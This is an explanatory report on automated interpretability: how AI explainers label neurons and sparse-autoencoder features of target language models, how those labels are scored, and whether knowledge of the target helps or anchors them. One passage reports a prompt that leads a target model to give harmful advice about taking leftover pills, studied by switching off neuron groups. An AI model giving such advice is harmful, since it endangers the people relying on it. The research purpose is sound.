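# How Much an AI Explainer Must Know About the System It Explains

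## What is an AI explainer, and what could it know about its target?

An AI explainer is an AI model that describes in words what happens inside another AI model, called the target model. For each part of the target it examines, the explainer writes a label, a short description such as "legal terms and court case references". People did this work at first, but even a small language model has hundreds of thousands of parts to label.

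An explainer starts with some knowledge of its target because it has learned from a great deal of public text, including research on how language models work. Whoever runs it can also tell it about the target's design, its training text, and what it cannot do. This knowledge might make the explainer's labels more accurate, but it might also lead the explainer to report what it already assumed.

### Neurons, features and circuits

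A language model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how GPT models do this. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, which a series of blocks then updates. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from other tokens, and a second layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes on the result. The updates accumulate in the residual stream, and the model converts the stream's final state into a probability for every possible next token.

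An activation is the set of numbers inside the model at one layer and position while it processes an input. A neuron is one slot among those numbers. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, defines it as the output of a single dimension of any network component. A neuron's activation is therefore a single number, high on some tokens and zero or close to zero on most. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model that was the target of much of the early work, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in all.

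Neurons are hard to label because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual hypothesis about why this happens. A model may have more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each one as a direction in activation space (a particular mixture of many neurons), and these directions overlap. Researchers call a direction a feature when they treat it as one unit of meaning.

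Researchers find features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE that Cunningham and colleagues trained takes an activation x and computes c = ReLU(Mx + b), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros and each entry of c measures how strongly one feature is present. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = Mᵀc. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises total feature activity, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. One of the resulting features responded mostly to apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the target's predicted probability of a following "s".

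A circuit is the set of components that together carry out one task inside a model. *Zoom In* (2020) introduced the study of circuits, based on the idea that the connections between neurons contain meaningful algorithms. In one much-studied task, the model should complete "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". To find the components responsible, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a second sentence with Vanessa in Bob's place, save the activations, and paste some of them into the run on the first sentence. If the answer moves towards "Vanessa", the components whose activations were pasted carried the name.

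### From texts to a label and a score

The standard way to label a neuron or feature with a language model comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL. Both models are now old, but the procedure still underlies most evaluation of SAE features, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026). The procedure has four steps.

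1. Run a large number of texts through the target and keep the ones that activate the unit most. In the account that Lee and colleagues give, there were 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from the target's training data, and the top five went forward.
2. Show these excerpts to the explainer, with the unit's activation beside each token on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask for a one-sentence label. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, reprint a case in which a neuron gave 2 to "information", 4 to "Internet", 4 to "telecommunications" and 6 to "networks". The explainer answered "Terminologies related to computer networks".
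3. Give the label to another model, the simulator, together with fresh texts. The simulator never sees the unit. It has to predict the activation on every token from the label alone.
4. Correlate the predictions with the real activations. The result is the simulator score.

The fresh texts often combine strongly activating fragments with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain that neurons activate rarely, so a purely random sample may contain very few activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a later version of the protocol that uses five of each.

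The correlation is Pearson's, over all tokens pooled. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives the formula, with a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones, and bars for averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

An invented example of five tokens shows how it behaves. Suppose a feature gives these activations on the fragment "see you on Monday morning", and a simulator makes these predictions from four candidate labels:

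| | see | you | on | Monday | morning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | |
| "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "words with a capital letter" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "words about time" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.79 |
| "verbs" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.32 |

For "days of the week", the real activations average 2, and they differ from that average by −2, −2, −2, 6 and 0. The predictions also average 2 and differ from it by −2, −2, −2, 8 and −2. Multiplying each pair of differences and adding the products gives 4 + 4 + 4 + 48 + 0 = 60. The squared differences add up to 48 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions. The score is 60 divided by the square root of 48 × 80, which is 0.97. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because it depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their scale.

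Two of the labels in the table have the same score but mean quite different things. No arithmetic on this fragment can distinguish them, but a text containing "Paris" or a lower-case "monday" could.

Real scores are much lower. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports labels for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of those labels scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Cunningham and colleagues list scores for the first five features in one of their SAEs, ranging from 0.57 (the number 5, with some weaker activation on names) down to −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object").

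The level of a score can also mislead, because a number like 0.2 can come from the make-up of the test set. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen found that GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160, while a rule that never read the label averaged 0.227. The released files list each neuron's five most activating texts first, and the rule predicted 1 on every token of those five and 0 elsewhere. The simulator had not seen that order, so it could not have exploited it. Chen adds that the result does not show published rankings of features to be wrong.

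Van der Ben and colleagues examined a different weakness by scoring the same features repeatedly while varying the evaluation. For simulator scores on one small target, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59 percent of the variance, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7 percent. Scores averaged over many features were far more stable than scores for individual features. A sensible comparison between an explainer with knowledge of its target and one without would therefore test both on many units with the same texts.

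### Faithful or merely plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. A faithful label is therefore true of what the target computes, whether or not readers find it convincing.

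Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also objected to comparing explanations with answers that people wrote in advance, because those answers reflect human expectations about what the model should do. They thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable and wanted researchers to measure it by degrees.

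Replacing the human judge with a simulator removes the bias that comes from human expectations, but the simulator may add its own. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that an explainer can get a concept wrong and still score well if the simulator gets it wrong in the same way. The paper proposes using different models for the two jobs, but this seems unlikely to be enough when both were trained on much the same text.

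An explainer can also know what a unit responds to without knowing what it does. The OpenAI summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the simulator score is the same either way. Bills and colleagues had a test for this called ablation scoring, which Atkinson and Feucht describe. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the target's output shifts, then does the same with the neuron held at its average activation. The score is one minus the ratio of the first shift to the second. It is 1 if the predictions work as well as the real activations and 0 if they work no better than the average. The test takes a lot of computation, and Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation.

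*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) independently tested whether each neuron activates on all the texts its GPT-4 label picks out and on no others, and whether it plays the causal role the label implies. Even the labels to which the original method gave the highest confidence scores showed high error rates and little or no causal effect.

Nobody has found a way to observe faithfulness directly. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still use proxy measures that rest on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model. So a finding that some piece of knowledge made labels "more faithful" means only that the labels scored better on a particular test.

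### Three kinds of explainer and four sources of knowledge

The explainer in the Bills procedure is one-shot, meaning that it reads a fixed set of example texts and activations and answers once. If the examples happen to fit a wrong label, it has no way to detect the error.

A verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activations and describes them in words. Barez names LatentQA and Activation Oracles as examples in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*.

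An agent has tools and can run experiments. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early one, MAIA, which studied image models. To find out what a neuron activates for, for example, MAIA could fetch the images that activated that neuron most, generate new images from a written prompt, edit existing ones, and use the resulting activations to plan another experiment. Other agents label the components of circuits.

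Knowledge about the target can reach any of these in four ways.

An explainer can get information about its target from its prompt. The prompt that Li and colleagues reprint includes the sentence "Each neuron looks for some particular thing in a short document." This claim about the target is false for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. A more recent prompt, in *DLM-Scope* (2026), states more carefully that some neurons activate only on specific words, while others activate on most words of any sentence that contains a certain concept. Prompts can now also include a model's raw weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, reports a finding by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues that frontier models, GPT-6 Astra in particular, can interpret and modify these weights when they receive them as text.

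But a longer prompt is not necessarily better. Lee and colleagues tried several layouts of the same evidence. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, plain excerpts followed by a list of the most activating tokens gave an average simulator score of 0.212. Adding brackets around those tokens and their activation values lowered it to 0.197, and the original layout, with a number beside every token, scored 0.172. With GPT-4, the differences were within the noise. These tests varied the layout of the evidence and not the explainer's background knowledge, so they are only indirectly relevant, but they suggest that extra detail can make a weak explainer perform worse.

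An explainer may share weights or training data with its target. It may be a copy of the target, or it may have learned similar concepts from the same text. Researchers use the term "privileged access" for any advantage a model has over an outside explainer in explaining itself.

**The explainer recalls published research.** A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and stores in its weights. For a well-studied target, this can include the answer. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 neurons have been public since 2023. Chen raises this problem for Jev, a commercial model used as a simulator in part of the study. Its makers do not disclose its training data, so it may have seen those labels. The circuit for the sentence about Alice and Bob has also been published. An explainer that names the circuit's components correctly may have found them or read about them, and its labels would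 look the same either way.

**The explainer runs an experiment.** The information comes from the target, so the result can contradict what the explainer read in its prompt or remembers from a paper, provided the explainer chooses an experiment that could come out either way.

### Narrowing the search, or anchoring it

One hypothesis is that knowledge about the target narrows the search to labels that could be true of it. For example, some language models convert all text to lower case before they process it. An explainer that knows its target does this can rule out "words with a capital letter" as a label for the feature that activates on "Monday" without running an experiment, because the target never processes capital letters.

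The rival hypothesis is anchoring, or staying close to a starting assumption when the evidence points elsewhere. Suppose the target does receive capital letters as input, and the feature does respond to them. An explainer that remembers papers describing many date features may settle on "days of the week" and interpret all later evidence on that assumption.

Both can be true, as Bayes' rule shows. In the odds form of the rule, a reasoner takes the odds between two labels before an experiment and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one label than under the other. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a study. In this example, background knowledge favours the wrong label 9 to 1, and each independent experiment favours the right one 3 to 1. The table compares the odds for the right label in this case with the odds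 for an explainer that starts with no preference and for one whose background knowledge is correct.

| Experiments | Knowledge favours the wrong label | No preference | Knowledge favours the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 81 to 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 243 to 1 |

The misinformed explainer needs two experiments to get back to even odds and a third to reach 3 to 1, which the explainer without a preference reached after one. A misinformed one-shot explainer whose fixed evidence is worth a single experiment stops at 1 to 3 and reports the wrong label, even though it has made no reasoning mistake. Real anchoring, in which the explainer also discounts its evidence, would be worse. If it treated each 3 to 1 result as 1.5 to 1, it would need six experiments to favor the right label.

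How often the knowledge is correct matters just as much. In a variant of the example, the explainer can run only one experiment, which points to the right label three times in four. An explainer with no preference follows the result and is right 75 percent of the time. An explainer with a 9 to 1 preference keeps it whatever the result, because 3 to 1 evidence cannot outweigh a 9 to 1 preference, so it is right exactly as often as its background knowledge is. Under these assumptions, knowledge helps if it is correct in more than 75 percent of cases and does harm below that.

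All of this assumes that the experiments can separate the labels. An explainer that also uses its assumption to choose the experiments may pick ones that can't. If it assumes the label is "days of the week", it will naturally test "Tuesday" and then "Friday". The feature activates on both, as it would if it responded to capital letters, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1 after any number of such tests. An explainer that counts each activation as a confirmation will even grow more certain. Testing "Paris" would separate the labels, but the explainer's assumption gives it little reason to do so.

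## Do labels improve when the explainer sees how a unit is wired into the target?

The texts that activate a unit show which inputs turn it on. An explainer that reads only those texts has to guess which earlier parts of the target switched the unit on and what the unit then does to the target's output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron whose automated label missed its effect on the output. The neuron, in layer 28 of Meta's small open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, pushes the output towards "John" in two prompts with little else in common, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The label was based on activating texts and does not mention John. A list of the tokens that the neuron promotes would have given the explainer that name.

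Several groups have now given explainers evidence of how a unit is wired into the target. Unlike background knowledge, this evidence concerns one unit and comes from the target itself. An explainer that is wrong about language models in general could still interpret it correctly.

### Reading a unit's effect from its weights

An active neuron or feature adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The target multiplies the final state of the stream by the unembedding matrix to give every token a score, or logit. Multiplying the unit's vector by the same matrix therefore gives a rough list of the tokens that the unit makes more or less likely.

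In an invented example with two-number vectors, a feature adds (2, 1) to the stream. If the unembedding holds (3, 1) for "week" and (−1, 2) for "vote", the feature raises the logit of "week" by 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 and leaves the logit of "vote" unchanged, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. The list is approximate because later layers also read the vector and may change its effect.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) gave lists like this to an explainer, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o mini. Their VocabProj method computes the list from the weights and gives the explainer the 50 tokens at each end. Their TokenChange method measures the effect by running 32 short random excerpts through the target, forcing the feature to a high activation, and listing the tokens whose logits change most. The baseline, MaxAct, gives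 the explainer activating texts, as Bills and colleagues did.

They scored each label with two tests. For the input test, another model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. A tie counted as a failure, so a label failed if its feature stayed at zero on all ten sentences. This is probably why some scores fall far below 50 percent.

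In the output test, the experimenters amplified the feature while the target continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They repeated this with two random features, and a judge model picked which of the three sets of continuations best matched the label, so guessing would succeed one time in three.

The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test and the output test, in that order. The 95 percent confidence intervals range from ±1.3 to ±2.8 percentage points.

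| Evidence given to the explainer | Gemma-2 SAE features, residual stream | Gemma-2 SAE features, MLP | Llama-3.1 SAE features, residual stream | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts (MaxAct) | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Tokens from weights (VocabProj) | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Tokens from amplifying (TokenChange) | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
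| All three in one prompt | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |

Labels based only on output evidence were worse at predicting what activates a unit but mostly better at predicting what the unit does, although for the Llama SAE features VocabProj did worse than activating texts on the output test too. The last row matters most because it adds output evidence to the usual texts rather than replacing them. For the Gemma residual-stream features, the labels gained 10 points on the input test and almost 16 on the output test. For the Llama neurons, the input score barely changed and the output score rose by 5 points. The extra evidence did not clearly make labels worse in any case.

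Knowing a feature's output helps to predict its input, presumably because the tokens that the feature promotes help the explainer choose between several patterns that fit the same few texts.

The comparison is imperfect. Most of the MaxAct labels came from public collections, though Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked 1,080 features and found that those labels matched ones they generated themselves. They also report that the results are sensitive to the prompt. Putting more work into the same texts can also help as much as adding evidence, at least on the input test. For the Llama neurons, the research lab Transluce had already produced labels by writing several candidates from activating texts and keeping the one with the best simulator score. These labels scored 89.8 on the input test, higher than any of the combined prompts, but only 39.0 on the output test.

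### A feature for events that promotes words for time

Feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma-2 2B, Google's small open model, shows how a label can change. According to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, the inputs that activate it most are "Inauguration", "Election", "Race", "funeral" and "opening". The explainer wrote the label "References to political events and milestones" from the activating texts. This label is already somewhat narrow, because funerals aren't usually political.

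The feature promotes the tokens "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The explainer saw only the output side and wrote a label about measuring time and planning events.

Neither label is enough on its own. The first doesn't show that amplifying the feature would favour words for days and months, and the second would make a reader expect the feature to activate on "Monday". Together, they suggest that the feature activates on an event and prepares the target to output a word for when it happens, as in "election year" or "inauguration day".

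This feature comes from a sample of 100 that Gur-Arieh and colleagues examined by hand. The input and output labels were similar for 41 of them. For 23, including this one, the two labels described different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Every label in the sample had passed both tests, so a label can evidently pass and still leave out a lot.

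Output evidence is also available when no texts in the dataset activate a feature. In some Gemma-2 SAEs, up to 29 percent of features are dead in this sense. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output labels and token lists to create 1,600 prompts for each dead feature in a sample. Of these features, 62 percent in the residual stream and 9.1 percent in the MLP activated on at least one of their prompts. Some successes may be luck given that many attempts, but in most cases a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough to activate the feature.

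### Labels that need no explainer

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called WeightLens to produce labels without an explainer, so an explainer's assumptions can't affect them. WeightLens works on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but use sparse features to approximate an MLP layer's output from its input.

This design makes the connections between features easy to compute. If an earlier feature writes the vector d and a later one reads along the vector e, the earlier feature's direct contribution to the later one is

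contribution = activation × (d · e).

Unlike the activation, d · e is the same for every text because it is computed from the weights alone. WeightLens uses these fixed connections in three steps.

1. Compare the vector the feature reads along with the embedding of every token, which is the list of numbers the target first assigns to it. Keep the tokens whose match is exceptionally strong, at least 4 standard deviations above average for GPT-2.
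2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens from their labels to the list.
3. Run the candidate tokens through the target and keep those that really activate the feature.

The label is the list that remains after the program merges different forms of the same word. The third step matters because a connection that looks strong in the weights can be noise.

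Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored about 250 features per layer with an evaluation called FADE. It measures clarity (whether a model can use the label to write activating text), responsiveness (whether the feature activates more on such text than on random text), purity (whether the feature stays quiet on unrelated text) and faithfulness (whether altering the feature changes the output as the label implies). The baselines were labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and labels from a second method that also relies on activating texts.

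WeightLens generally matched or beat these baselines on clarity and responsiveness. The baselines did better on purity, because a list of tokens misses features that depend on a particular context. Faithfulness was low for every method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy in the target, where changing one transcoder feature rarely has a large effect.

Scores were comparable when GPT-4o mini turned the token lists into a sentence, so for these simple features the explainer added little to what the weights already supplied. But the method could label only 58.8 percent of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7 percent in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4 percent in Llama-3.2-1B. The Neuronpedia labels for the remaining features were also poor, so these features seem hard to label from either kind of evidence.

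Some features may not have the kind of meaning that labels usually describe. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares each SAE feature's weights with four parts of the target. Two are the token embeddings, which indicate the tokens a feature recognises, and the unembedding, which indicates the tokens it predicts. The other two are the query and key weights of the next attention layer. Attention compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to determine where to bring information from, so a feature that changes queries or keys can redirect information without representing any word.

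Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens are close in spelling and meaning and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of features in two Gemma-2 models qualified. The exact share depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspecting features, but a language model's blind judgments mostly matched the classification (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.83).

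They also removed semantic features from running models and measured the logit of each feature's top token. In 88 to 100 percent of pairs, the logit changed more than it did for a matched non-semantic feature. Removing features whose weights marked them as specialists in queries typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature.

This work sorts features rather than labeling them, so it gives no score to compare with an explainer's. It does suggest that activating texts can provide only limited information. If a feature mainly directs attention, an explainer that is given only texts and asked to name their common theme will probably name a theme instead of describing that function.

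### Tracing what drives a unit and what it drives

Weights alone give little information about units that depend on context. For these, Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a second method, CircuitLens, which traces the unit's connections on particular texts. For each text, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the activation through attention and hides the tokens that contributed little. The explainer sees the remaining fragments. In the full version, it also sees the generated words that the unit influenced.

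One feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B shows why hiding tokens can help. The texts that activate it share no obvious theme. Showing only the contributing tokens reveals that the feature responds when a text refers back to something specific, often through words such as "this", "former" or "latter". Another feature, in layer 21, activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

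Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored CircuitLens with FADE against the same baselines. CircuitLens's labels were the strongest across layers, especially on the measures of input, when it used texts from the 2.3-billion-token dataset that one baseline had used. They remained competitive with only 24 million tokens. Using the same dataset rules out better texts as the reason for the improvement, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring, because CircuitLens also groups the texts, labels each group separately and merges the labels.

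Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, object that activating texts and lists of promoted tokens both focus on the place where a unit activates. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Effects can also appear far from their source, and more than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token.

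ADAG gives the explainer two profiles. The input profile estimates how much of the unit's activation came from each token in the prompt. The output profile estimates how much the unit contributed to the logit of each likely next token. It multiplies the unit's activation by the rate at which the logit changes with that activation. If the activation is 4 and the logit of "Austin" rises by 0.5 for each increase of 1 in activation, the estimated contribution is 2.

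The system groups neurons with similar profiles and averages each group's profiles. One explainer then writes labels from prompts in which brackets mark the most influential tokens. Another writes labels from the possible next tokens, each shown with its contribution on a scale from −10 to 10. Simulators score both kinds of label by correlation.

Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups of neurons that help the target answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers had previously picked out these groups by hand. An expert wrote competing labels from the same evidence the explainers received. The input labels scored about the same, 0.774 for the explainer and 0.779 for the expert. The explainer's output labels scored higher, 0.812 compared with 0.648 for the expert's. The explainer had an advantage because the system kept the best of its 20 attempts.

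Both sides in this contest saw the profiles, so the result shows how well a model can use them compared with a person, but not whether the same explainer would have done worse without them.

Interventions test the labels more directly, and the results are mixed. The target normally answers the Dallas question with "Austin" at 96.5 percent probability. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent, which fits the label.

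Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that gets the target to give harmful advice, such as taking five leftover pills at once, in 28 percent of attempts. Switching off a group of neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88 percent, as expected from the label. But switching off another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", reduced it to zero. If those neurons deflected unsafe requests, switching them off should have made harmful advice more common.

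In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used agents to explain neurons. The study accompanies Cammarata's argument for studying neurons directly, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Its target was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a far larger and newer model than the others in this section. For each neuron, they traced a subcircuit made up of the earlier neurons that drive it in a given text and the later neurons that use its output. They then grouped the subcircuits into "modes", or distinct functions. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "Tornado".

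A judge model used the agents' descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. In a test similar to ablation scoring, the researchers silenced a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. The simulated activations repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage to the target. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

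The first result is the easiest to achieve. Random passages rarely mention Colorado, so the vaguer label "US states" would probably do nearly as well. It is much harder to write text that beats a huge corpus when the description is wrong. But all three figures measure the complete system, so they don't show how much the subcircuits contribute.

### Scores that reward descriptions of the input

Evidence about a unit's outputs can also fail to improve labels if the scoring method doesn't take it into account. Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the SPAR research programme, began with Delphi, a widely used labelling library from EleutherAI that shows the explainer activating texts. They checked its labels for 50 Gemma-2 features by hand and judged 19 to be failures. In 7 of those 19, the feature was about what comes next in the text, but the label described only the input.

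Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could look up the tokens a feature promotes and use the feature to steer the target. On 27 features, its labels averaged 81.6 percent and Delphi's averaged 83.8. This is only weak evidence against using output information, because the agent rarely used the tools that supplied it. The score also measured how well a model could predict which sentences and tokens activate the feature, and a description of the output does little to improve that prediction. As Parkhamchuk and Payne refined the agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's.

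Their feature 11 shows the drawback. A human expert worked out that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications. The expert's label scored 55 percent on predicting which sentences activate the feature, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues could detect the benefit of output evidence partly because they tested for it separately.

Labels can also be tested on practical tasks. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both what makes them fire and what they add to the output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the target about as well as trained methods did. A label that was badly wrong about a neuron's effect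 would be a poor guide to steering, even if its simulator score was high.

### What about general facts?

All of this evidence concerns individual units. An explainer might also benefit from facts about the target as a whole, such as how many layers it has, how its tokenizer splits text, or how much text it can process at once. Several of the same studies show that such facts are relevant to what a label should say.

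Layer depth is the clearest case. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that features tied to particular tokens are common in the early layers of Gemma and Llama and rarer in the middle layers. Arora and colleagues' finding about nearby tokens also supports this. An explainer that knew a unit came from layer 1 would have good reason to prefer a label about specific words over one about a paragraph's theme.

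A feature's depth can also indicate which evidence to trust. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices for embedding and unembedding. Liu and Deng found that its early features often line up with the tokens the model reads and almost never with the tokens it predicts, while late features do the opposite. A list of promoted tokens for an early Llama feature is therefore likely to be mostly noise, and an explainer that didn't know this might base a label on it. Gemma-2 uses one matrix for both, and its early features line up with both the tokens it reads and the tokens it predicts.

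But some units depart from these tendencies. An explainer that expects layer 1 features to respond to single words may give a single-word label to the rare one that depends on context. As in the Bayes' rule example, whether knowing the tendencies helps overall depends on how common such exceptions are.

The direct way to test whether knowing the architecture improves labels would be to add general facts about it to a labeller's prompt, or remove them, and keep everything else the same. None of the experiments described above does this. They vary the evidence about each unit, and often the procedure as well, so their gains can't be credited to knowledge of the architecture.

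In a fairly simple test, the same explainer would label the same units from the same texts under three prompts: one with no general facts, one with true facts, and one with false facts, such as a claim that a layer 2 feature comes from layer 24. If true facts improved the scores, the knowledge would be useful. The explainer would be anchoring if false facts pulled its labels towards what is typical of layer 24 even when the texts supported different ones. The test would need many units, because scores for single features are unstable, and it would need to score labels on both inputs and outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pipeline already does both, and its prompt would need a change of about one sentence.

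## Must an explainer assume how the target represents things?

Anyone who uses an explainer must first choose what it will label, and that choice involves assumptions about how the target represents things. Labeling single neurons means assuming that a neuron is a sensible unit. Labeling SAE features means assuming that the target stores meanings as directions and that the SAE has found the right ones. These assumptions are harder to check than the target's number of layers.

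An explainer must assume something about how the target represents things. Without some limit on what an account of the target may look like, far too many accounts fit, so testing them all would not identify a single account.

### Why an unrestricted search matches everything

Researchers use a test called causal abstraction to decide whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. The test requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables.

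1. Run the target on one input and translate its activations into the algorithm's variables.
2. Replace one variable with its value on a second input, translate the result back into activations, and let the target finish from there.
3. Make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

If the answers agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm counts as a description of the target.

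In an invented example, a tiny target reads two switches and answers "yes" when exactly one is on. Its middle layer has a single activation. One proposed algorithm counts the switches that are on and answers "yes" if the count is 1. Another checks whether the switches differ.

| Switches | Activation | Count | Same or different? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 1 | 0 | same | no |
| Only the second on | 2 | 1 | different | yes |
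| Only the first on | 3 | 1 | different | yes |
| Both on | 4 | 2 | same | no |

Both algorithms pass the test. Suppose the target is running on "both off" and the experimenter replaces the counting algorithm's count of 0 with a count of 1. The map translates this into activation 3, and the target outputs "yes", as the counting algorithm does. Replacing "same" with "different" in the other algorithm also leads to activation 3 and the output "yes".

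Limiting the map can separate the counting and comparison explanations. Suppose a variable may only rise, or only fall, as the activation rises, which is roughly what linear encoding means for a single number. This allows the count, which goes 0, 1, 1, 2, but rules out the comparison, which goes from "same" to "different" and back. Counting is then the better explanation only because of the limit, since there is no new evidence from the target.

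The same trick works on larger networks under two conditions. First, the target must give every input a different activation, so that each activation identifies its input and the map can assign it the values the algorithm would have computed. Second, some activation must lead to each answer the algorithm might require, so that the map can translate a changed variable back into an activation that produces the right answer. A map this flexible contains the whole algorithm, so agreement between the algorithm and the target is no evidence of what the target does.

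In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. They also found maps that perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for the Alice and Bob task, which those models cannot do.

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps. Most researchers use them because they believe models encode features linearly. Without this restriction, researchers have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

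A limit doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which are simple true-or-false rules like the one for the switches. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. A single algorithm could also match different parts of one network. If explanations aren't unique even in networks this small, an explainer's preference among them must depend partly on something other than the target.

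Researchers may need to assume that a model encodes things linearly, but that assumption can be false. If encoding were strictly linear, adding more of a direction would produce more of the same effect, and adding two directions together would produce both effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested steering vectors, which are directions that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered the model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a task of its own, but adding them together steered it towards an unrelated task.

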